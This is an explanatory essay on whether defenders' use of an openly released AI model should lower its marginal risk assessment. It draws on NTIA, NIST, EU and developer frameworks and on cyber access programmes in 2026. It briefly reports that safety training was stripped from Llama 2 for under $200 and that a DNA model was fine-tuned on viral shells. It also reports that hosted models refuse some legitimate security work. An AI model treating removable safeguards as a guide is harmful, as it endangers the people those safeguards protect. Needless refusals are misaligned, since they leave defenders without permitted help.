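# Counting the defensive uses of an openly released AI model in its marginal risk assessment

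## What a marginal risk assessment compares

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Before a release, the developer or an outside reviewer can carry out a marginal risk assessment, which estimates how much harm the release would add to the harm that would occur anyway. The usual concern is that attackers, such as criminals looking for software flaws or a group trying to grow a dangerous virus, will use the model. But defenders use these models too. A hospital's security staff can search their own systems for flaws that criminals could exploit, and a public health laboratory can use a model to help watch for outbreaks. A reviewer may lower the risk estimate to account for this protection, and the reduction is called the defensive credit. Whether to give any credit, and how much, depends first on which situations the reviewer compares.

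### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training sets them by running the model on a very large number of examples. A developer can publish the weights, or it can offer a hosted model, keeping the weights on its own servers and letting people use the model through a website or programming interface.

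The *Background* chapter of a July 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, describes three consequences of openly releasing a model. Users can customise the model in ways its developer never intended. The developer can no longer see what they do with it or withdraw their access. Users can also run the model on their own machines without sending any data to the developer, which keeps both a hospital's patient records and a criminal's plans private.

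Nobody can undo an open release, because people who have downloaded the weights can keep and share them even after the download site deletes its file. The French company Mistral AI published its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls it. Limiting who may download the weights does not reliably contain them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point to Meta's LLaMA 1, which leaked in March 2023 although Meta meant it for approved users.

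Openly releasing a model also removes most of the safeguards that a hosted model has. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the research centre GovAI, covers five current practices: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, further training of the finished model (to make it refuse harmful requests, for instance), monitoring use, controlling access, and testing before deployment. Release ends the developer's monitoring and access control, except for what companies hosting copies agree to do. The published model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but that training can soon be removed. NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 while keeping the model's performance. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the whole Llama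 2 family cost around $6 million.

Filtering the training data is somewhat harder to get around, since a user cannot extract what the model never learned. But a user can teach the model the missing material by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new data. NTIA quotes a comment from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security about Evo, a model of DNA sequences. According to the comment, less than a month after Evo's release, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans.

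If the provider of a hosted model finds that it underestimated a danger, it can tighten the filters or close accounts. A developer that has published a model's weights has few such options, so an error in its pre-deployment assessment, including giving too much credit for defensive uses, is very hard to correct later.

### The baseline

Marginal risk is the change in expected harm that a release causes:

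marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The second quantity is the baseline, which is never zero because people commit fraud, break into networks and look up facts about pathogens without any help from a new model. If an open-weight model gives accurate information about a virus that a reader could also find on Wikipedia, it adds little to the existing risk.

A reviewer might compare the release with the world as it stands today, or with a world in which the developer offers the same model as a hosted service. Kapoor and colleagues allow for both, and warn against assuming that the hosted service would be safe, because users get around its safeguards too. NTIA sets a stricter test. A risk counts as marginal only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from search engines, smaller models and other existing technology,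 and greater than the risk from open-weight models already in circulation. NTIA applies the same test to benefits, so a defensive benefit does not count as marginal if defenders could get it equally well from a hosted model.

NTIA cautions that releasing an unsafe model is not wise merely because equally unsafe ones exist, even if its marginal risk is low. It also cautions that most research examines models that developers have already released. Such research can describe the baseline fairly well, but it gives only limited evidence of what the next model will add.

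### Six steps, and the two places where defence comes in

Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea of marginal risk into a six-step procedure based on how computer security specialists analyse threats. They applied it to automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to search other software for flaws that an attacker could exploit.

1. **Threat identification.** The reviewer names the misuse and the people who would attempt it. Here these are individual hackers, small groups and attackers with state backing, who differ widely in resources.
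2. **Existing risk.** Attackers already have tools for the job. Fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until something breaks, are decades old, and the penetration-testing kit Metasploit is free. Attackers also need only one working flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
3. **Existing defences.** Organisations layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything, scan their own software, and pay outsiders "bug bounties" for reporting flaws.
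4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** In February 2024 the team knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for flaws with open-weight models. Nor was it clear that a hosted model would have stopped them, because a request to find flaws looks much the same whoever makes it.
5. **Ease of defending against the new risk.** Defences change in response to attacks. Language models can extend the reach of OSS-Fuzz, a popular fuzzing tool, and Google uses models in its VirusTotal service to explain what a malicious file does.
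6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** The analysis assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and will invest in using them, and that more capable models will not upset the balance between attack and defence.

On this basis the team judged the marginal risk from automated vulnerability detection to be low. They reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images altered to show real people without their consent, because open-weight models had already caused clear harm there and good defences were hard to find. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete.

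The favourable result for cybersecurity is out of date, because it rested partly on a lack of evidence in early 2024 and open-weight models have become far more capable since. According to *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a 2026 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. The procedure does not depend on that result, and a reviewer can repeat it with new evidence.

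Defence comes into the procedure at steps 3 and 5, and the two are easy to confuse. For example, a mail filter that already catches most fraudulent messages will also catch many of those that criminals write with a new open-weight model. The filter is there whether or not the developer publishes the weights, so it belongs in the baseline and is not an effect of the release. A reviewer who leaves it out will overstate the risk, because the filter limits what attackers gain from the release.

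Suppose a hospital's security staff download the new model and use it to find and fix a flaw in the software that holds patient records. If they could not have done this otherwise, the release gave them defender uplift, which is the added ability to prevent, detect or repair harm that defenders gain from a release. A reviewer can grant defensive credit only for this uplift.

Kapoor and colleagues make room for defender uplift under step 5, where they note that open models "may also contribute to such defenses". But not everything under that step is defender uplift in this sense. Google could have added its explanations to VirusTotal without anyone publishing weights. Kapoor and colleagues are optimistic about cybersecurity mainly because defenders have better access to their own systems and can analyse the signals from them at machine speed, and they say this holds whether the model is open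 or proprietary. If so, this advantage is a reason to expect good defences, but a weak reason to credit a particular release with them.

The procedure also does not determine whether to release a model. The team acknowledges that the procedure offers no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its marginal risk, and that it ignores what would be lost by not releasing. A reviewer can therefore complete all six steps and still not know whether to subtract anything for the hospital's repaired software.

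### Where two US documents put defensive use

NTIA deals with the problem by listing risks and benefits separately. Its chapter on public safety begins with the risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and from offensive cyber operations. It then turns to the benefits, starting with cyber defence. The agency's example is Security-BERT, a threat-detection model fine-tuned from an open one. Defenders can run such a model on sensitive data without sending the data to another company, and can trim it to suit their equipment and budget. NTIA also argues that any gain in a model's offensive ability can serve defence, because defenders can use the same ability to find flaws and fix them.

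These arguments are not equally strong under NTIA's own test for marginal benefits. Open weights make it much easier to keep data in-house. A hosted model can find flaws as well, so only part of that benefit comes from publishing the weights. The agency concedes that many developers do their most effective defensive research internally. The chapter does not quantify the risks or the benefits or calculate the difference, so readers have to weigh them themselves.

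The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) has a narrower scope. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the document is usually called NIST AI 800-1. It covers only the additional risk that people will deliberately misuse a model, and it defines marginal risk in those terms. Developers should compare the model with a baseline that includes the tools attackers already have, existing barriers, and how well society is prepared. The main text mentions benefits mostly indirectly. It says a developer may revise its planned safeguards when its tolerance for risk changes, and gives "increases in expected benefits" as an example of a reason for such a change.

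The appendices go slightly further. In the one on chemical and biological misuse, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that assessments can consider existing controls, such as outbreak surveillance and the screening of DNA orders, "and how foundation models might enhance such measures and controls". This passage allows for counting defensive uses more clearly than any other in the document. But considering them is optional, and the institute does not explain how to estimate the enhancement or whether to deduct it from the risk.

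The U.S. AI Safety Institute's appendix on cyber misuse works through a numerical example of marginal risk, but the calculation leaves out what defenders do with the same model. Suppose a model automates a task that takes up 20 per cent of the time an attacker spends on an operation. The remaining work takes 0.8 of the original time, so the attacker can mount 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many attacks. If harm rises in proportion, the marginal risk is 0.25 times the baseline harm. The Institute cautions that real effects will seldom be this regular, since the extra targets may be harder to break into, or cheaper attacks may draw in more attackers. Elsewhere in the appendix, it recommends giving verified defenders early access to very capable models, while warning that organisations are slow to install fixes and that many old systems can no longer receive them. It says only that whether defensive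 uses can counteract offensive ones will vary, and that "further study is needed".

As of 2026, AI 800-1 is a voluntary draft. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* announced this second version in January 2025 and invited comments until 15 March, and NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) page lists it as a "Second Public Draft". No final version appears to have followed, although NIST has since issued AI 800-3 and AI 800-4. By March 2026 the institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the focus areas that NIST (2026) listed for it included the adoption of American AI, competition with China and secure deployment. It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its newer guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), concerns AI agents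 that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take, rather than misuse.

### One release, four answers

An example with invented figures shows how much the missing term can affect the result. Suppose one kind of cybercrime costs a country $100 million a year, and a new open-weight model would let criminals mount 25 per cent more attacks, as in the institute's arithmetic. Suppose defenders would also use the model to find and fix flaws, so that a smaller share of attacks succeeds.

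| What the reviewer enters | Harm without release ($m) | Harm with release ($m) | Marginal risk ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers' use only | 100 | 125 | +25 |
| Also defensive use that cuts successful attacks by 10% | 100 | 112.5 | +12.5 |
| Also defensive use that cuts successful attacks by 30% | 100 | 87.5 | −12.5 |
| The same 30% cut, when a hosted model would have achieved 20% | 80 | 87.5 | +7.5 |

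The break-even point is a cut of 20 per cent, since 125 × 0.8 = 100. A larger cut means the release reduces harm overall, provided that defenders had no other way to get the same help. In the last row, the developer could have offered them a hosted version, which they would have used to cut successful attacks by 20 per cent. For simplicity, we assume the hosted version gives criminals nothing. Harm without the release is then $80 million, and publishing the weights adds $7.5 million, even though defenders do better with the open-weight model than with the hosted one.

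## Whether defensive uses belong in the assessment

A reviewer who expects defenders to use an open-weight model can handle those uses in three ways. The first is to leave them out and estimate only what attackers gain, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute did in its worked example on cyber misuse. The second is to report them beside the risk as a benefit, as NTIA did, so that the decision-maker has to weigh the two. The third is to lower the estimate of a particular harm by the amount of that harm defenders would prevent with the model. In the invented cybercrime example, whether the release appeared to add harm or reduce it depended on this choice.

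### The argument for subtracting

The argument for counting defensive uses has two premises. Marginal risk is the change in expected harm that a release causes, and defenders change that harm when they use the released model to stop attacks. If both are true, an estimate that ignores defensive use will be too high whenever defenders use the model to prevent harm they could not have prevented without it.

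The premise about marginal risk is a definition, so a critic can only object that it is the wrong thing to measure. A cautious reviewer may prefer to know how much harm attackers could add if defenders did nothing. That figure is useful, but it measures attacker uplift, and a reader who mistakes it for marginal risk will draw the wrong conclusion. The definition also lets a reviewer subtract only the harm that the model helps prevent. Helping chemists design a better battery may do a lot of good, but it prevents no cyberattacks, so it cannot lower an estimate of cyber risk.

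The premise about defenders is a factual claim that may hold for one tool and fail for another. Security specialists were arguing about such tools long before language models. Metasploit, which dates from 2003, includes a collection of exploits, pieces of code that each take advantage of a known flaw. A hospital can run it against its own network to see which flaws an intruder could actually use, and an intruder can run it too. Critics say such tools let people with little skill carry out attacks they could not have written themselves. Supporters answer that serious criminals have exploits anyway, and that many organisations will not fix a flaw until somebody demonstrates it.

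A reviewer who counts every break-in that used Metasploit, but leaves out those that testers used it to prevent, sides with the tool's critics without looking at the evidence. By that method, almost no security tool would be worth publishing. To subtract the defensive benefit from the harm, the reviewer has to find out how many attackers had no other exploits and how many tests led to a repair.

Fuzzers deserve more credit for defensive use than Metasploit does. A software company can fuzz a program before selling it, when attackers have no copy, and its engineers can fix the flaws they find. Metasploit shows only that a flaw can still be exploited, and someone still has to install the fix. A capable open-weight model can both find new flaws and write exploits for known ones, so neither tool is a safe precedent for it. The wide acceptance of both tools also doesn't prove that they reduced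 harm overall, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

### Objections to subtracting

A model protects people only when someone uses it and acts on the result. After the release of GLM 5.3-flash, a cheap open-weight model, the blogger jyn wrote in *a year to fix security* that AI can now find and fix flaws faster than people can, and that "the hard remaining part is deploying the fixes". This is a good reason to reduce the credit for defensive uses, but not to set it at zero. Attackers face a similar problem, since a criminal gains nothing from a flaw until an exploit is running on a victim's machine. The reviewer should therefore discount both sides for unused capability. The discount will often be larger for defenders, because they have many systems to repair.

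The people who gain protection may not be the people who suffer the attacks. *The dual use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point, arguing that small organisations, local governments, individuals and the volunteers who maintain free software may lack the tools or expertise to use AI defensively. Suppose a release saves banks $10 million and costs small clinics $8 million. Total harm falls by $2 million, but this figure does not show the clinics' loss. It may also be wrong, because if criminals who can no longer rob the banks turn to the clinics, part of the banks' saving is harm that has only moved. A reviewer can deal with both problems by estimating the effect on each group before calculating the total.

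Catastrophic losses are harder to handle. Suppose a release lets defenders prevent $500 million a year of small thefts, but adds a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an attack on power grids that would cost $1 trillion. The expected cost of that attack is $100 million a year, so subtraction gives a net saving of $400 million. If the true chance is one in 1,000, the expected cost is $1 billion and the release does more harm than good. Nobody can reliably tell those two probabilities apart before a release. A country also cannot recover from some losses the way a bank recovers from fraud. It is safer to estimate catastrophic harm separately and subtract only the protection that reduces it, such as repairs to the software that runs the grid.

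Developers have a financial interest in a generous estimate of defensive uses. Artzi observes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that the chip maker Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips, and that Hugging Face makes its money from a platform for sharing models. Companies that sell hosted models have the opposite interest. jyn notes that Anthropic has a financial motive to warn people off open models, though jyn agrees with the warning. Credit for defensive uses is especially prone to wishful thinking because so much of it rests on forecasts. A developer can test how well a model breaks into computers, but it can only guess how many hospitals will use the model next year.

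Bias of this kind is a reason to have outsiders check the estimate and to publish the added harm and the protection separately, as well as the difference between them. A net increase in harm of $5 million might come from $10 million of added harm and $5 million of protection, or from $1,000 million of added harm and $995 million of protection. In the second case, an error of 1 per cent in either figure could turn the net increase into a net decrease.

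The remaining objection, that protection in one field cannot cancel risk in another, is correct. Finding flaws in hospital software does not stop an engineered virus. The balance between attack and defence may also differ by field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. A reviewer might therefore give a model some credit for cyber defence and none for biology. The reviewer should list the gain in one field and the risk in the other side by side, because whoever decides on the release still has to weigh them against each other.

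It is therefore sound to subtract the protection that defenders are likely to put in place, if it prevents harm of the same kind and similar severity as the harm the model could cause. How much to subtract depends on conditions that researchers were studying before open-weight models became powerful.

### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when publishing AI research prevents more misuse than it causes. In 2019 OpenAI had delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared misuse. Critics answered with arguments from computer security, where researchers commonly publish a flaw after warning the software's maker. Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers were borrowing these arguments too readily.

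They argue that publication helps attackers most when they can apply the knowledge but could not have obtained it otherwise. The people who gain most are in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the published work but not to produce it. They add that published weights are especially useful to people who cannot afford to train a model.

On the defenders' side, they list five conditions:

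- whether defenders would have had the knowledge anyway
- whether they can understand and apply it
- how many more people or organisations will work on a solution because of the publication
- whether an effective solution exists
- how easily and cheaply the solution can spread.

Software flaws meet these conditions well. The maker can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. Locks meet them much less well. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system by hand, building by building. For some viruses, such as HIV, there is no vaccine. Nuclear research helps defenders least, because the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium does not help anyone build better shelters against a nuclear attack.

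Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason was that AI misuse tends to exploit social habits. In one case, criminals used a computer-generated voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. Nobody can patch people's tendency to trust a familiar voice the way they would patch a software flaw. Software that detects AI-generated material is of limited help, because attackers can train their models to evade it.

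This conclusion needs some adjustment for 2026, when much of the concern is about models that find software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe thought openness favours defence most often in software. But while a researcher who reports a flaw gives the maker a head start on fixing it, a developer that publishes a flaw-finding model lets everyone search for flaws that no maker knows about yet. The credit therefore depends heavily on whether the makers have searched their own software first.

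Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a common defence of publication, that another group will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask what the whole field should do. This conflicts with NTIA's test, which compares a release with the open-weight models already in circulation. A reviewer can defend either approach but has to apply it to both attackers' and defenders' uses. It would be inconsistent to dismiss attacker uplift because a rival model offers the same abilities, and then credit the release with protection that defenders could get from that rival.

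None of these conditions is quantified. A later taxonomy, *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024), likewise leaves measurement to future research.

### What happens as both sides invest more

A powerful new AI model makes it easier for both attackers and defenders to search for software flaws, so both can do much more of it. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe studied what happens when both sides increase their efforts together. Their model of software attacks suggested that extra investment favours attackers while investment is low and defenders once it is high enough.

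A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders, searching independently, each find a share p of them. Attackers can use any flaw they find that defenders have not fixed. If defenders fix everything they find, that leaves 100 × p × (1 − p) usable flaws. If they fix only half, that leaves 100 × p × (1 − p/2).

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if defenders fix half |
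|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

In this model, if defenders fix every flaw they find, the danger rises until each side finds half the flaws, then falls almost to zero as searching improves further. This fall happens only if defenders fix more than half of what they find. Otherwise, better searching always helps attackers. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) similarly argues that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. However, the assumption that the two sides search independently may be too pessimistic. If both used the same AI model, they would probably find many of the same flaws, which would help defenders who search first.

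The pattern does not hold for every technology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) recounts that Garfinkel and Dafoe found large differences between military cases, with missiles likely to favour the attacker. The paper suggests that some AI abilities may also favour the attacker. For example, even a very good model for predicting protein structures might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model.

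Some researchers doubt that it is useful to ask whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that "offense-defense balance" can refer to the likelihood of attack, the damage, the cost or the difficulty, and that policymakers should try to improve the defenders' position whatever the balance is. That is reasonable advice for a government planning its cyber policy, but a release reviewer has a narrower task and can avoid most of the ambiguity by measuring expected harm.

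### The dispute in 2026

The argument became more urgent in 2026. In April, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. By August, the Chinese company Z.ai had an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, that was nearly as good at hacking. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights by two weeks because of this ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

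Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and computer security, argues for wide access in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (July 2026). He says defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their own software before releasing it. He also says they have more to gain, because a skilled and well-funded team of attackers can already break into any organisation it chooses. His concern is "who adopts the capabilities in what way and how fast". In another post, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he urges policymakers to put less effort into denying attackers access and more into helping defenders adopt AI.

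Most of this supports counting defensive uses for hosted models. Saxe wants companies to offer their strongest cyber abilities widely through closed models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse, and expects attackers to avoid monitored services. His argument for open weights is different. He concedes that stronger American open-weight models would give attackers "more capability in the shadows", but thinks it would be worse if much of the democratic world ran its computers with models under China's indirect control. That may be a good reason to publish a model, but it concerns a separate risk, so a reviewer should list it beside the estimate of criminal misuse rather than subtract it from the estimate.

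In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026) re-examined a claim he had made a few weeks earlier in his newsletter, Interconnects, that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had become open-weight in April. He had argued that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and that, over a month after its release, there was little public sign of change. He did expect more cyber incidents, but "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". A run of critical software flaws and reported hacks followed in October.

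At the end of that month, Lambert largely stood by the argument but said he was nervous about it and was not a cyber expert. He expected a costly period in which the software industry has to change how it works, and he now doubted that "fine" was the right word for it. He also gave more credit to the AI safety researchers who had predicted instability without exaggerating it. He still thought attackers need several things to go right before a flaw causes harm, and that open models help balance attack and defence.

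Lambert was mostly arguing about the size of the harm. An increase in incidents would still be a positive marginal risk even without a disaster, and a quiet month is weak evidence because victims may take longer than that to discover or report a break-in. In his earlier Interconnects post, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he welcomed the delay of 6 to 18 months before open models match what closed laboratories can do. That delay gives defenders time to prepare with hosted models, but it does not show that publishing the weights afterwards adds protection.

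Advocates of restriction start from the loss of control over who uses the model. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that most proposed safeguards assume a company can keep dangerous users away from its model, which is impossible once anyone can download it anonymously. Advocates can accept that defenders benefit and still object to release, because if a hosted model can give defenders most of the same help, publishing the weights adds little protection and gives attackers considerably more access. The argument is weaker for defenders such as hospitals that cannot send their data to an outside company or pay for the service, since they may depend on open weights.

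A different worry is that defence will eventually fall behind. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* favours openness as a starting point, but predicts that AI will speed up the invention of new weapons of mass destruction. It expects that engineers may be able to protect infrastructure from these weapons, but that human bodies will stay about as vulnerable as they are now. If that is right, the credit justified by today's cyber defence is a poor guide to how reviewers should assess later models with greater biological abilities.

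### What the EU code and developers' frameworks allow

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code covers the most advanced models. Companies that sign it agree to release a model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". They must judge this for "each identified systemic risk" and for the overall risk, with a safety margin for uncertainty, so better cyber defence cannot offset an unacceptable biological risk.

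The code leaves some room for counting defensive use within the assessment of a single risk. Developers must estimate the probability and severity of harm, and defenders' use of the model could lower either. The code's list of possible sources of risk includes the "offence-defence balance, including the potential number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors". That description mentions only attackers, although the term covers defenders too. The code's examples of safety measures also include "offering tools for other actors to use to mitigate the systemic risks", so a developer could count defensive software that it supplies with the model.

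But the European Commission's rules for accepting a risk contain no clause for deducting benefits. They also normally require developers to define risk levels by what a model can do. A model that can carry out a serious cyberattack reaches the same capability level whether or not hospitals use it for defence. Developers may, however, add estimates of harm to their definitions of risk levels.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 follows the approach of reporting benefits beside risks. The company promises to assess the risk that remains after its safeguards, then explain whether and why it believes "the identified risks are justified by corresponding benefits". Defensive use could be one of those benefits, though the clause does not mention it. Anthropic also uses "marginal risk" more narrowly than NTIA does, to mean an argument that its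 own risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". This argument adjusts the baseline and gives no credit for defence. If it plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a test based on safeguards, under which the company will not deploy models with a "High" level of dangerous capability "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". On that wording, a large defensive benefit would not be enough by itself to justify deployment. In September 2026, *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the higher "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and that it needed stronger safeguards for release. Defensive use plays a larger part in OpenAI's proposals on access. *Democratic governance of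 frontier AI, part II* calls for equipping defenders "before cyber offensive capabilities become widely available".

Thinking Machines, which publishes open-weight models, considers the state of society's defences when deciding how openly to release a model. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a staged release. Selected defenders can first use a hosted model to find and repair weaknesses, and vetted defenders can fine-tune it to build protective tools. The public then gets monitored access, and the company may later release the weights. At each stage, it aims to "choose the most open option the evidence supports".

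Under this approach, defensive use can change a release decision without being subtracted from the risk. Repairs that defenders make during the hosted stages are already in place when the company considers publishing the weights, so they belong in the baseline. They may make publication safer, but the reviewer cannot count them again as a benefit of publishing. Thinking Machines did not need to count defensive benefits to release its Inkling models. It tested the models, had outsiders test them, and tried to bring out their worst abilities by fine-tuning. It then concluded that they were unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It has not yet settled how to measure whether society is ready for a more dangerous model.

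## Who would have comparable tools without the release

The baseline for a release depends on who could get a substitute, meaning another tool that does the job as well as the released model. If the developer kept the model's weights private, a hospital's security team, a state intelligence agency and a petty criminal would have very different chances of getting one. A reviewer therefore needs separate baselines for defenders, sophisticated attackers and opportunistic attackers.

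Sophisticated attackers are state agencies and well-funded groups that can find another route when a developer restricts access. Opportunistic attackers have few resources and act only because a tool is cheap and easy to get. Many real attackers fall between the two. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, finds that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated, and proposes describing an attacker by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A ransomware gang, for example, may have skill and money but little patience. It might buy someone else's access to a hosted model, but it would be very unlikely to spend a year training its own.

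Whether a tool counts as a substitute also depends on the task. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that one model might replace another for finding software flaws but not for breaking into a network unaided, reconstructing an attack or installing fixes. The reviewer therefore has to assess substitutes separately for each task.

### Routes to a substitute

Commey names several ways to obtain a substitute without the release. People can develop a model themselves, use one that a rival or foreign company publishes, steal or leak the weights, or buy access through a middleman. They can also distil a hosted model, which means training a new model on its answers. Defenders can also use hosted models openly and apply for vetted access, in which the provider checks who they are and then relaxes some of the model's refusals.

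| Route | Defenders | Sophisticated attackers | Opportunistic attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosted model | Available, but refuses some security work | Available, at the risk of detection | Available, at the risk of detection |
| Vetted access | Available if the provider approves | Only by deceiving the provider or hijacking an approved account | Rarely |
| Earlier open-weight model | Available with enough hardware and skill | Available | Available, often through a hosting company |
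| Theft of weights | Illegal | Possible | Beyond their means |
| Distillation | Too costly for most | Possible | Beyond their means |
| Resold access | Forbidden in vetted programmes | Possible | Possible if cheap |

Some of these routes are open only to people willing to break the law or a contract. This is the main reason restricting a model might delay a hospital more than a foreign intelligence service. But it might not, since the hospital can apply for vetted access and the intelligence service may find the weights well guarded.

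Earlier open-weight models are the only option that all three groups can use without anyone's permission. In July 2026, Hugging Face's staff ran the open-weight model GLM 5.2 after hosted models refused to help them analyse a break-in. But a group that can download a model may still lack the hardware to run it. Commey notes that the developer Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, for its open-weight Kimi K3. A state agency can afford that, while a clinic or a lone criminal would have to use a smaller model or rent time on someone else's copy.

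Similar test scores are also weak evidence that one model can replace another. Zhang recounts that before its release in August 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, but OpenAI still concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities.

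### Anthropic's vetted access

Defenders can do a lot with ordinary hosted models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reviewing code, patching known issues and triaging security alerts among the tasks that need no special approval. Defenders have more difficulty using these models for work that looks like an attack, such as studying malicious code or checking whether a flaw is exploitable. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

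Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. It first offered the model through Project Glasswing, announced on 7 April 2026, to a group that included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits (*Project Glasswing*, 2026), so cost was not much of an obstacle for them.

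In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 organisations had Mythos at that point.

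Counting only those 200 organisations understates what they could protect. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. If Microsoft uses Mythos to fix a flaw in Windows, a clinic outside Glasswing gets the fix too. That protection belongs in the baseline. But Glasswing partners are unlikely to look for mistakes in how the clinic set up its own servers, so an open-weight model might add protection there.

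On 6 October Anthropic opened a much wider programme with three tiers, all of which include Mythos models:

- **Defense Access** covers responding to incidents, analysing malicious code and confirming flaws. Individuals can apply, including bug hunters and volunteers who maintain free software, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
- **Red Team Access** covers authorised attacks on an organisation's own or a client's systems. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users. The target is two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower.
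- **Specialized Access** covers testing critical systems such as power grids and flight software, for up to 25 users per organisation. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government, and moved existing Glasswing members into this tier.

The expansion changes the baseline. In April, a reviewer could fairly assume that almost no hospital had a model like Mythos. By December, a hospital with a paid account and reasonable security could apply for one and might get an answer the same week. A reviewer who used the April baseline in December would credit an open-weight release with help that the hospital could get elsewhere.

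### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends for most security teams, reduces refusals on several general-purpose models for tasks such as incident response and malware analysis. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for cybersecurity and covers authorised penetration testing and writing exploits. Individuals can apply for Blue if they verify their identity, pay for a plan and use a physical security key. Red is for organisations. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval for either tier.

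The access tiers differ widely in offensive work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of how often its models carry out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or linking several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of these requests with ordinary safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0 per cent.

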